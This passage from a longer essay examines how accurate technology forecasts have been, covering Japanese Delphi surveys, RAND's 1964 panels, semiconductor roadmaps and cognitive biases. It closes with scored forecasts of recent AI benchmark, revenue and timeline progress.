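We can also look for optimism in Japan's surveys by tracking how forecast dates changed, because the organisers asked about some technologies repeatedly. If the forecast date moves one year later for every year that passes, the expected wait stays the same. If it moves half a year later each year, the expected wait is shrinking, but only half as fast as the experts first expected. The table gives this rate for some of Yokoo's examples.

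| Topic | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Years moved per year passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing cancer metastasis | 1993 (in 1977) | 2007 or 2011 (in 1992) | 0.9 or 1.2 |
| Preventing cancer metastasis | 1993 (in 1977) | 2023 or 2032 (in 2009) | 0.9 or 1.2 |
| Controlling city traffic | 1983 (in 1971) | 2003 (in 1992) | 1.0 |
| Large solar cells over 20% efficient | 1998 (in 1987) | 2004 (in 1992) | 1.2 |
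| Nationwide emergency medical network | 1986 (in 1971) | 1990 (in 1977) | 0.7 |

In 1977, experts expected techniques to prevent metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, to be in practical use in 16 years. In 1992 they still expected to wait 15 or 19 years. The organisers had put the topic in both the medical and the life-science sections, and the two answers differed by four years, so a difference of a few years between surveys may only reflect who answered. In the ninth survey, experts forecast a preventive drug for 2023 and its general clinical use for 2032. The 1977 topic was about practical use, so 2032 is the fairer comparison. By that measure the wait had grown from 16 years to 23.

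The forecast date for traffic control moved back by almost exactly one year per year overall, but not steadily. It moved 13 years later between 1971 and 1977, with the same wording, then only two years in the next ten and five in the five after that. The first two surveys described an integrated system for the largest cities. The third described wide use in cities of more than half a million people, which the panels later judged partly realised. By 2005 the experts were forecasting when there would be systems to manage the demand for travel, and the ninth survey included traffic lights that communicate with car engines. Part of the delay therefore comes from organisers asking for something more ambitious once the old aim was in reach or had lost its appeal.

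Solar cells show why a forecast's exact wording matters. Experts in 1971 expected cell materials with an efficiency above 20% by 1984, and the panels judged that forecast realised. The topic that slipped required the same efficiency from large cells made of amorphous silicon, which manufacturers can deposit in thin layers. The ninth survey replaced the amorphous silicon requirement with one for low cost. Its experts expected engineers to establish the technology by 2019 and general use to follow by 2027.

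A technology can get closer even as its forecast date is postponed. Over six years, the forecast date for an emergency medical network slipped by four years, so the expected wait fell from 15 years to 13. A reader of the 1977 survey could have seen that the wait was shrinking, and Japan did largely build such a system.

These examples overstate how often experts were too optimistic. Organisers have little reason to ask again about a technology that has arrived, so surveys repeat questions about late technologies and drop those about technologies that arrived on time. Yokoo also chose the metastasis and traffic topics to illustrate postponement. These examples show that experts can repeat the same error for decades, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

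### Topics that came early

Some technologies came sooner than the experts expected. When panels graded each of the first five surveys about twenty years later, they judged that 20–30% of the topics forecast for later dates had already happened at least partly.

The share was much higher in life science. In the fifth survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics, nearly half of the field's total, to be realised after 2010. The panels judged that 29 of the 46, or 63%, had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Energy and space also had many long-range topics, but only one or two in each field came early. Yokoo suggests that experts assume too readily that medical and biological research must take a long time, and that Delphi surveys are generally bad at predicting breakthroughs.

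The panels identified thirteen topics from the fifth survey whose forecast dates were more than five years too early, nine of them in life science or health. They included direct links between brains and computers, artificial cells, and an explanation of the biology of emotion. Another was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which experts had forecast for 2017.

All thirteen forecasts were only partly realised, so they are weak evidence of pessimism. One was that gene therapy would become practical for many inherited diseases by 2016. By 2009 doctors had treated patients in trials, but European regulators did not approve a first gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2012. A strict judge could have called this forecast too optimistic. A partial grade for the AI topic is even harder to interpret, because the topic's wording doesn't specify how closely a program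 must mimic thought.

Cloning is a clearer case because the event has a definite date. Just before February 1997, experts answering the sixth survey forecast that scientists would clone livestock from body cells in 2015. That month, 18 years before the forecast date, researchers announced they had already done it with Dolly the sheep. Experts in 1971 had expected a technique for cloning laboratory animals from body cells in 2000. The two topics are not identical, but 2000 was much closer to the actual date than 2015.

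Yokoo thinks this shows a weakness of publishing a median, which can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming. A whole panel could also easily miss one. The experts in 1997 may have known more than their predecessors about how often cloning had failed, but a long series of failures does not necessarily show how close researchers are to success.

### How both findings can be true

Japanese panels graded the first survey in 1996, and their grades help explain the apparent conflict. Of the survey's 644 topics, about 204 were due by 1995 but had not happened even partly, so they were late. About 20 were due in 1996 or later but had already happened at least partly, so nearly all were early. Another 64 were not yet due and had not happened. The remaining 356 were due by 1995 and had happened at least partly, but nobody recorded when.

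Suppose that Fye's and Mullins's finding applied to those 356, with half coming before their forecast date and half after. An auditor who scored only the topics that had happened would count 198 early and 178 late, and could reasonably conclude that the experts had no bias. Counting all the topics gives a different result:

- late: 204 + 178 = 382, or 59%
- early: 20 + 178 = 198, or 31%
- not yet known: 64, or 10%

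The same calculation for the second survey gives 49% late, 30% early and 21% not yet known. The even split is an assumption, but the first survey's result does not depend heavily on it. Most of that survey's topics were late if more than a third of the 356 came after their forecast date.

Unresolved forecasts could make a similar difference in Mullins's audit. If half of the 236 dated events came later than forecast, and so did the events in all 187 forecasts without a timing error, 72% of all the events would have been late. That is an upper limit, because some of the 187 did not concern late events and some of the dated events came exactly on time. Still, the finding that early and late errors were balanced applies only to events that happened.

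Generous grading also makes the Japanese experts look less optimistic than they were. Giving a partial grade to an overdue topic removes it from the 204 that were definitely late, and giving one to a topic that isn't due yet adds it to the early group.

Subjects did differ, but the differences explain less. Energy and transport had many unrealised topics, and life science had many that were realised early. But two of the clearest examples of excessive optimism, the prevention of metastasis and an HIV vaccine, are also medical topics. Subject also can't explain why Fye's audit found a balance between dates that were too early and too late, because the audit covered only technology. Knowing the field would help a forecaster guess whether a date is too early or too late, but not reliably, and forecasts about AI have erred in both directions too.

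Most likely, experts' dates for the technologies that do arrive are sometimes too early and sometimes too late, but experts also expect many technologies that arrive much later or never. Adding a fixed number of years to each forecast does not correct this well. It would not have made the forecast of a worldwide ISDN network come true, because the internet removed the need for one. A forecaster would do better to keep the date and add a substantial chance that the event will not happen within the period.

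### Planning and wishful thinking

One proposed cause of optimism is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take or how much it will cost, even when similar tasks have overrun before. People who make this mistake take an inside view, in which they imagine the steps of their own project and leave too little room for problems they have not thought of. Taking an outside view means starting from how long similar projects took. For example, a council that expects to build a tram depot in three years might find that half of comparable depots took more than four and a half years, and plan for four and a half instead.

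*From Nobel Prize to project management* reviews 70 years of cost data from transport projects and describes the first use of the outside view on a real project, a tram line in Edinburgh. These projects had managers, and much of the evidence concerns costs. Experts in a foresight survey usually predict when many other people will do work that nobody has planned. The planning fallacy may affect these experts too, but data on transport projects can't show whether it does.

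The experts who made the metastasis forecasts seem to have taken an inside view. In 1992 they may have considered how well researchers understood the spread of cancer and what remained to be discovered. If they had also looked at the surveys from 1977, 1982 and 1987, they would have seen that experts each time expected a wait of about 15 to 20 years, and they might have doubted their own answer.

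Yokoo notes that forecast dates normally fall 15 to 20 years after the survey. The survey's format could also explain this pattern, without anyone having planned the research badly. The questionnaires covered about thirty years, so an expert who thought "not soon, but some day" may have picked a year near the middle.

Tichy's results fit the planning fallacy in one respect, because the people most involved in a technology were the most optimistic about it. But they also had more to gain. The review of transport projects distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners make a project look better than it is to win approval. Foresight surveys can tempt experts in a similar way. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the British government intended its programme to tie public spending on science more closely to wealth creation, so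 an expert who wanted funding for a field had a reason to make it look promising. Comparing business experts with academics cannot separate this motive from sincere enthusiasm.

Desirability bias is the tendency to think something more likely because one wants it to happen. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, looked for it in six Delphi studies. Participants gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The difference shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. This evidence is more direct than the evidence for the planning fallacy, because it comes from Delphi surveys themselves.

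The study by Ecken and colleagues still does not show that wishful thinking makes forecast dates too early. It examined probabilities, and someone can be too confident that a technology will arrive without expecting it too soon. It also did not compare the answers with outcomes, and desirable developments may be more likely because people work to bring them about.

*Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) reviews research on how experts' judgement can go wrong, including through the planning fallacy, desirability bias and anchoring. Anchoring, which means staying too close to a number one has already seen, could affect a Delphi panel in either direction, since the first-round median may be too early or too late.

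Organisers could easily test for wishful thinking. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* recommends checking whether experts' ratings of desirability correlate with the probabilities they give. An auditor could also check whether those ratings correlate with timing errors. If wishful thinking affects dates, welcome developments should tend to come later than forecast, and unwelcome ones earlier. The slow progress against metastasis fits that pattern. But gene therapy and artificial sight were just as welcome, and they are among the topics that the Japanese panels judged to have arrived more than five years earlier than forecast.

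## Whether the gaps between successive milestones were too short or too long

Experts can date technologies too early without placing them too close together. To check the spacing, an auditor would have to compare the predicted time between two events with the actual time between them. Apparently nobody has published such an audit. Fye and colleagues found that early and late errors balanced, but they scored each date on its own, as did Mullins. The Japanese reviewers did not record the years in which technologies were realised.

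The remaining evidence is individual sequences of forecast milestones in old documents. A handful of these cannot show what usually happens, partly because people remember the famous ones. But a few clear exceptions would be enough to disprove the claim that forecast gaps always err in the same direction.

### How two uncertain dates make an uncertain gap

The error in a gap is the later milestone's timing error minus the earlier one's. Suppose an engineer in 2026 expects machines to pick strawberries commercially in 2036, and raspberries, which bruise more easily, in 2038. If both machines are late by the same number of years, the gap is still two years, but if all the work takes 30% longer than the engineer expected, the gap grows to 2.6 years.

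The engineer cannot know the timing errors in advance, but may know how large such errors usually are. If the standard errors of the two dates are σ₁ and σ₂, the standard error of the gap is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if a delay to one machine doesn't help predict a delay to the other, and 1 if the errors always rise and fall together. Suppose the two dates have standard errors of 3 and 3.6 years in both cases. The forecast gap of 2 years then has a standard error of 4.7 years if the errors are independent, and 1.6 years if their correlation is 0.9. If the errors follow a bell curve, the raspberry machine has about a one in three chance of coming first when they are independent, and about a one in ten chance when they are correlated.

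The errors in two forecasts are probably highly correlated when the forecasts are for fruit-picking machines that share cameras, grippers and investors. The correlation is probably lower when the second milestone needs a new law, a new source of money or a different branch of science. Nobody seems to have measured it for technology forecasts. The quantitative trend forecasts in Mullins's audit missed by 5.4 years on average, so if the errors in two such forecasts were independent, the predicted gap between the two milestones would typically be wrong by seven or eight years.

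Gordon and Helmer found that the range between their panels' quartiles was, on average, about as long as the wait until the median date, with the median a third of the way along the range. An event that a panel expected in 20 years would therefore have quartiles of about 13 and 33 years, and one that it expected in 25 years would have quartiles of about 17 and 42. These ranges overlap so much that the five years between the medians mean little. Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident that an event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave it even odds. Both patterns suggest that the experts' uncertainty grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, as it would if they were mainly unsure how fast progress in general would be. If they misjudged that speed, the gaps between events would be wrong as well as the dates.

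Subtracting one median date from another can give a misleading gap, even when both dates come from the same person. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. Two milestones arrive in 2030 and 2031 in the first, in 2032 and 2040 in the second, and in 2040 and 2041 in the third. The median dates are 2032 and 2040, which are eight years apart, but the median gap is one year.

### From the Moon to Mars

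Gordon and Helmer's space panel is useful for studying the gaps between milestones because the organisers asked about the order of events as well as their dates. In the third round, they showed the experts a timeline of the dates most of them agreed on and invited objections to any date or to the order of any two events. The study gives numerical medians for only some events, but it lists all the events in order of their medians, so the stated medians set limits on the others.

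| Milestone | Forecast in 1964 | Actual | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 | 1 |
| People land on the Moon and return | 1968–1970 | 1969 | between −1 and 1 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | by 1984 | not by late 2026 | more than 42 |
| People land on Mars and return | by 1990 | not by late 2026 | more than 36 |

The first two forecasts were very good. The international consortium Intelsat completed its worldwide satellite network in July 1969, the same month that the American Apollo programme landed astronauts on the Moon after eight years, as *Chariots for Apollo* recounts. The panel had expected the two events to come no more than two years apart.

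The forecast gaps after the Moon landing were much too short. The panel expected a permanent base for ten people at most 16 years after the landing, and a Mars landing at most 22 years after it. More than 57 years have passed and neither has happened, so the gaps were too short by at least 41 and 35 years respectively.

Nobody can yet score the gap between the lunar base and the Mars landing, because neither has happened. The panel predicted both decades too early, but its estimate of the gap will prove right if astronauts reach Mars a few years after they settle on the Moon. They could also reach Mars first, which would make the predicted order wrong.

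The late Mars landing also makes another forecast gap too long. The panel expected the landing just before small, uncrewed probes left the solar system, which it forecast by 1990. Pioneer 10 passed the orbit of Neptune, then the outermost planet, in 1983. If "out of the solar system" means beyond the region that the solar wind fills, Voyager 1 got there in 2012. Either way, the probe came first, so the time from the Mars landing to the probe will be negative. An auditor who compared only the Moon and Mars landings would therefore conclude that the panel's gaps were too short, but comparing only the Mars landing and the probe would lead to the opposite conclusion.

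### Did only the early steps have funding?

One explanation for the space panel's record is that it knew the timetable for the early steps. The Apollo programme began in May 1961 with orders to land people on the Moon before the end of the decade. When the panel answered in 1963 and 1964, its landing date partly reflected what engineers had already planned and Congress was already paying for. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the experts agreed remarkably closely about events expected within 15 years, and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that space specialists expected to keep to. But 15 years from 1964 is 1979, well after Apollo's deadline, so the experts' agreement seems to have extended beyond funded programmes.

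Later events fit this explanation. In September 1969 a group advising President Nixon on what should follow Apollo reported that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years, which would have met the 1964 panel's date. The group recommended Mars as a long-range goal but did not give it overriding priority over the rest of the space programme. Its spending plans all required large increases after 1971, but NASA's budget fell.

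Funding is not the whole explanation, however. Two other items on the panel's list show that a milestone could miss its date with a funded programme in 1964 and meet it without one. The panel expected a Soviet crew to fly around the Moon by 1968. The Soviet government paid for such a programme and sent an uncrewed spacecraft around the Moon in September 1968, but no crew ever followed. NASA did not approve Pioneer 10 until 1969, five years after the forecast, yet the probe passed Neptune's orbit before the panel's limit of 1990. These are only two cases, and the panel could do little more than guess at Soviet plans.

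Funding and technical difficulty are also hard to separate, because difficult missions cost more and governments are less willing to pay for expensive ones. The panel's median date for making rocket propellant on the Moon was 1990, but a minority thought it would take at least fifty years, if it ever happened, because the machinery would be too expensive to transport. More than sixty years after the forecast, there is still no propellant factory on the Moon.

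A fairer test would be to ask experts how long a step would take once a government had agreed to pay for it. The weapons panel answered a similar question when it estimated how much a crash programme would shorten the wait for each system, but the organisers did not ask the space panel to do the same. No government has paid for a full programme to land people on Mars, so the claim that one would take 15 years remains untested.

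### Machines that translate and machines that reason

The 1964 automation panel had no equivalent of Apollo, and the outcomes of its forecasts are harder to date, so the actual years in this table are approximate.

| Milestone | Forecast in 1964 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Automated searches of legal information | 1974–1979 | 1973 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | about 2016 |
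| A machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 2020s |

Lawyers could search the text of court decisions by computer from 1973, when the Lexis service opened. Automatic translations became reliably grammatical around 2016, when large companies switched to neural networks. No machine came near the IQ milestone before the language models of the 2020s. The exact year depends on which tests count and whether the model had already seen the questions.

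The panel expected 11 to 16 years between automated legal searches and the IQ machine, but the actual gap was about half a century. It expected the same interval between grammatical translation and the IQ machine, and that gap was probably ten years or less. The panel predicted both translation and the IQ machine more than thirty years too early, but it overestimated the time between them by only a few years. Both depended on much the same advance in machine learning, so their delays were similar.

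That result depends on what counts as translation. Free translation software was available on the web by 1997. If a lenient judge accepted it, the actual gap would be at least 23 years, and the forecast gap would be too short instead of too long. Bauman lists automated translators among the study's successes but does not say when they arrived. A judgement like this can reverse the direction of a gap error without changing the realisation rate.

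Translation provides a second test of the funding explanation. In 1964 American government agencies were paying for research on machine translation. Two years later an expert committee reported that machine translations were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human ones, and most of the funding ended. As with Mars, the milestone came decades late after funding ended, but here it ended largely because the work was going badly. An auditor who recorded only the loss of funding would wrongly conclude that the experts had understood the technical problem and misjudged the politics.

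The panel also expected robots to be widely used as household servants and refuse collectors between 1979 and 1990, before the IQ machine. Language models can now answer IQ-test questions, but most homes have no robot more capable than a robot vacuum. Like many people at the time, the experts seem to have assumed that housework would be easier to automate than abstract reasoning because it is easier for people. Roboticists later learned that abstract reasoning is often easier to automate.

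### A slow forecast from the same study

The population panel expected gaps that were too long, the opposite of the space panel's error. Its median forecasts were 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, and the study suggests about 8 billion by 2100. The world reached these totals in about 1978, 1988 and 2022. The panel therefore expected gaps of 16 and 100 years, but the actual gaps were about 10 and 34 years.

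Bauman reports that the population forecast was about 80 years out, but this is based only on the last of the three figures. The error grew the further ahead the panel forecast, from 6 years to 12 to 78. The panel had expected growth to slow within a generation, and its forecast was well below a simple continuation of past growth. When something grows faster than forecasters expect, each milestone arrives early by more than the previous one did, so the forecast gaps between milestones are too long.

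Population is not a technology, but the population sequence is the least ambiguous in the study because all its milestones have passed and demographers largely agree on the dates. It also shows that the study's method did not itself push milestones too close together.

### Chip generations

The semiconductor industry has published forecasts of successive milestones for decades. ITRS (2001), an edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, reports that an American trade association produced the first roadmap in 1992 and two more in 1994 and 1997, each looking 15 years ahead. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan later joined. Companies and their suppliers used the roadmaps to plan which equipment and materials they would need.

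An early edition of the ITRS roadmap measures progress in generations, counting a new one each time the smallest features shrink to about 0.7 times their previous size. Two generations therefore cut the width of the features by about half, so about four times as many fit in the same area. The gaps between generations are easy to compare because each generation shrinks the features by the same proportion.

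At the start of the 2000s, the forecast gaps were too long. Data on memory chips put the 130-nanometre generation in 2002, a year later than the 2001 edition had planned, but still pointed to 90 nanometres in 2004, so the three-year gap had shrunk to two. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) acknowledged that this faster pace might continue, but its contributors agreed to forecast a new generation every three years until 2018. They may have doubted that the industry could keep up two-year steps, or may have kept the established figure until better data arrived.

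Whether three years was too long over the whole period depends on what "generation" means. According to EDACafe (2020), an electronics news site, the group that wrote the roadmap's successor complained that manufacturers no longer named generations after anything they measured. The number in each new name was simply about 70% of the previous one. The most advanced logic chips of 2020 were called "5 nanometres", but under the roadmap's original definition, half the spacing between the closest metal lines, they belonged to the 18-nanometre generation.

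Going from 90 to 5 nanometres takes eight steps, each multiplying the figure by 0.7. If the industry took those steps between 2004 and 2020, each took two years, and the roadmap's three-year gaps were too long. Going from 90 to 18 nanometres over the same period takes four and a half steps of about three and a half years each, which would make the roadmap's gaps slightly too short. This second calculation starts from memory chips and ends with logic chips, which had wider line spacings than memory in 2004. Correcting for this would bring the average closer to three years. The roadmap's long-run forecast was therefore about right by physical measurement, although the steps around 2003 were faster.

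The roadmap's forecasts of processor speed were much less accurate. In 2001 it forecast that the highest clock frequency, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, would rise by 41% a year. By 2013 the forecast was only 4%, so the predicted time for speed to double had gone from two years to nearly eighteen. Chips had become too hot for designers to keep raising the frequency, and ordinary processors still run at about five or six billion cycles a second. The 2001 forecast implied a gap of two years between processors running at five and ten billion cycles a second, but the actual gap is already more than a decade. The same organisation, with the same experts and in the same industry, predicted gaps that were too long for one measure and far too short for another.

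Roadmaps also influence what they forecast. A supplier that sees 90-nanometre chips listed for 2004 will try to have its equipment ready by then, and a chipmaker may try to beat the published date to get ahead of its rivals. The accuracy of forecasts for chip generations is therefore not a fair guide to how accurate forecasts will be in fields where nobody coordinates the work.

### Solar cells and cloned animals

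Japan's surveys covered some technologies at successive levels of difficulty, and Yokoo lists the forecast years. In 1982 experts expected amorphous silicon solar cells that convert more than 8% of sunlight into electricity to be in practical use by 1990. In 1987 they expected large cells with more than 20% efficiency by 1998, which suggests a gap of eight years. Panels judged that the first milestone had been reached but that the second had not been by the end of 2009. Unless the 8% cells arrived after 2001, the forecast gap was too short. Amorphous silicon cells have still not reached 20%.

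A second solar sequence runs from efficiency to price. The 1971 survey forecast cell materials with an efficiency above 20% by 1984. The 1977 survey forecast equally efficient materials at no more than a thousandth of the then-current price by 1995, a gap of 11 years. Researchers made the first silicon cell above 20% in 1985, one year later than forecast. After inflation, the price of solar panels fell that far only in the past decade or so, which makes the actual gap about thirty years. Unlike the amorphous silicon goal, this one was achievable but took longer, mostly because companies had to build and sell enormous numbers of panels before the price came down.

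By contrast, the forecast gap for cloning was 16 years too long. The forecasts were 2000 for laboratory animals and 2015 for livestock, which suggests a gap of 15 years. But livestock came a year before laboratory animals, as scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997 and mice cloned from adult cells in 1998.

These Japanese gaps are weaker evidence than the ones from RAND, because each combines the answers of different panels in different years. The experts who forecast cloned livestock for 2015 knew that nobody had yet cloned a laboratory animal from an adult's body cells, and they might well have put that milestone later than 2000. In another pair of cloning topics, experts in the 1971 survey expected the technique for laboratory animals in 2000, but those in the 1982 survey expected widespread use of reproduction techniques, including cloning, in 1999. Subtracting one date from the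 other would put the widespread use of cloning a year before its invention. No panel believed that, and the gap is negative only because the experts of 1982 were more optimistic than those of 1971.

Japan's newer surveys publish two dates for each topic. The gap between them does not have this weakness, because the same people give both dates at the same time. But most of these forecasts are recent or not yet due, and the gap is the time from invention to use, which may behave differently from the time between two levels of performance.

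### Estimating a journey in stages

Experts in these surveys usually dated each milestone separately, counting from the present. They might have given different gaps if the organisers had asked how long the second milestone would take after the first. Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people allow more time for a task when they consider its parts.

In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004), Kruger and Evans asked people how long they would need for tasks such as holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. People who first listed the parts of the task gave longer estimates than those who considered it as a whole, and in several experiments their estimates were also less biased. The effect was stronger for complicated tasks, which have more parts to overlook.

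Forsyth and Burt found something similar in *Allocating time to future tasks* (2008). In three experiments, people allowed less time for a whole task than the total they allowed for its parts. Rounding probably does not explain the difference. Someone who rounds every small job up to the next five minutes will add time with each one, but the difference remained in the third experiment, where people marked a line instead of writing a number.

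If experts behave in the same way, the gap between two milestones they date separately will tend to be shorter than the gap they would give if asked directly how long it would take to get from the first to the second. Suppose an expert puts one milestone 10 years away and the next 14 years away, without breaking the second into steps. If asked to list what must happen between them, the same expert might think of a new factory, a safety trial and a change in the law, and allow seven years instead of four.

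But these experiments involved tasks that people carry out themselves over minutes, hours or days. In technology, other groups may start the second step before anyone finishes the first, so adding up the stages can overstate the wait. Longer estimates are also not necessarily more accurate. Japanese experts already expected life-science topics to take a long time, and an exercise that made them think of further obstacles could have made their forecasts worse. To find out, organisers could randomly assign experts to date two milestones separately or to estimate the time between them, and later check which group was more accurate.

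### Is there a general direction?

The sequences do not support a uniform correction to forecast gaps, because adding the same percentage to every gap would have improved some forecasts and made others worse. Forecasters underestimated the gap from the Moon landing to Mars and from efficient solar cells to cheap ones. They overestimated the gaps between levels of world population and between chip generations around 2003, and they sometimes got the order of events wrong.

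Whether the gaps look too short or too long depends heavily on which milestones an auditor picks, partly because the gap errors in a chain of any length add up to the last milestone's timing error minus the first one's. For three milestones with timing errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the gap errors are e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂, which add up to e₃ − e₁. A late milestone in the middle makes the gap before it longer than forecast and the gap after it shorter, but doesn't change the total.

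Forecast gaps are therefore too short on average only if later milestones are delayed more than earlier ones, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. The Japanese surveys give some reason to think later milestones are delayed more, since topics that experts expected early were more often realised. But the later topics had also had less time to happen, and some may never happen. Mullins found that errors did not tend to grow with the forecast horizon, but counted only events that had already happened and left out the largest errors.

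An average error can also make it seem that forecasters put milestones too close together more often than they did. If two events happen in the order forecast, a ten-year forecast gap can be too long by at most ten years, but it can be too short by any amount. If the second event never happens, the error grows without limit. A single pair like the Moon and Mars landings can therefore outweigh several pairs whose forecast gaps were a few years too long. An auditor should report how many gaps were too short and how many were too long, as well as the average error.

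The first Japanese survey alone has 644 topics, and many describe related steps that the same experts dated in the same survey. Auditors have already judged which topics came true. To score the gaps, they would need to match related topics before looking at the outcomes, so that they could not pick memorable failures, and then find the year each event happened.

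## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Like the RAND panel that expected a machine to excel at IQ tests by 1990, some AI pioneers expected progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. For their 2012 review, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it in about 15 to 25 years, much as Japanese experts did with other technologies. The review also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error.

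Researchers had become more cautious by the early 2010s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Nobody can score those dates yet. But forecasters have scored many shorter-range predictions from the past few years, and most of the errors underestimated progress, the opposite of Simon's mistake.

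### Four surprises from a 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most carefully designed of these checks. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The participants included specialists and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's 2025 report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The organisers had fixed the questions in advance, so nobody could pick them later for their surprising outcomes.

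The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

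If these four events were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so anyone who underestimated those advances was likely to be wrong every time. If the events were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The experts did better either way, but these four misses are much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

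The climate results also suggest caution. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from climate experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

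### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Around the start of 2025, they predicted the best scores AI would reach by the end of the year on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
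|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change, but the same people were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. However, many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

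In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, reviews forecasts by several groups over a longer period. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Much of the evidence comes from a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

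Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI to be 80% reliable by the end of 2026 on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

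Todd attributes part of the error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts ended up halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects scores to rise by equal percentage points will predict high scores too late.

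These forecasts are one person's selection, partly graded by the person who made them. But Todd is frank about the misses, and the largest are too big for generous or harsh grading to matter much.

### How *AI 2027* is holding up

The AI Futures Project included many figures in its *AI 2027* scenario so that people could check them later. Lifland and Kokotajlo score each one by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. For example, if a company takes five months to reach a revenue that it reaches in four months in the scenario, progress is at 80% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at 70–90% in August, up from about 65% in February.

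The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, far below the figure of around $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic at that time.

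The measured pace also depends on the method of averaging. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The pace for the length of coding tasks AI can complete was either 104% or 66%, because the published graph contained an error and did not match the model behind it.

The scenario described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that they were generally too optimistic. Those median dates now look too cautious. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had advanced faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

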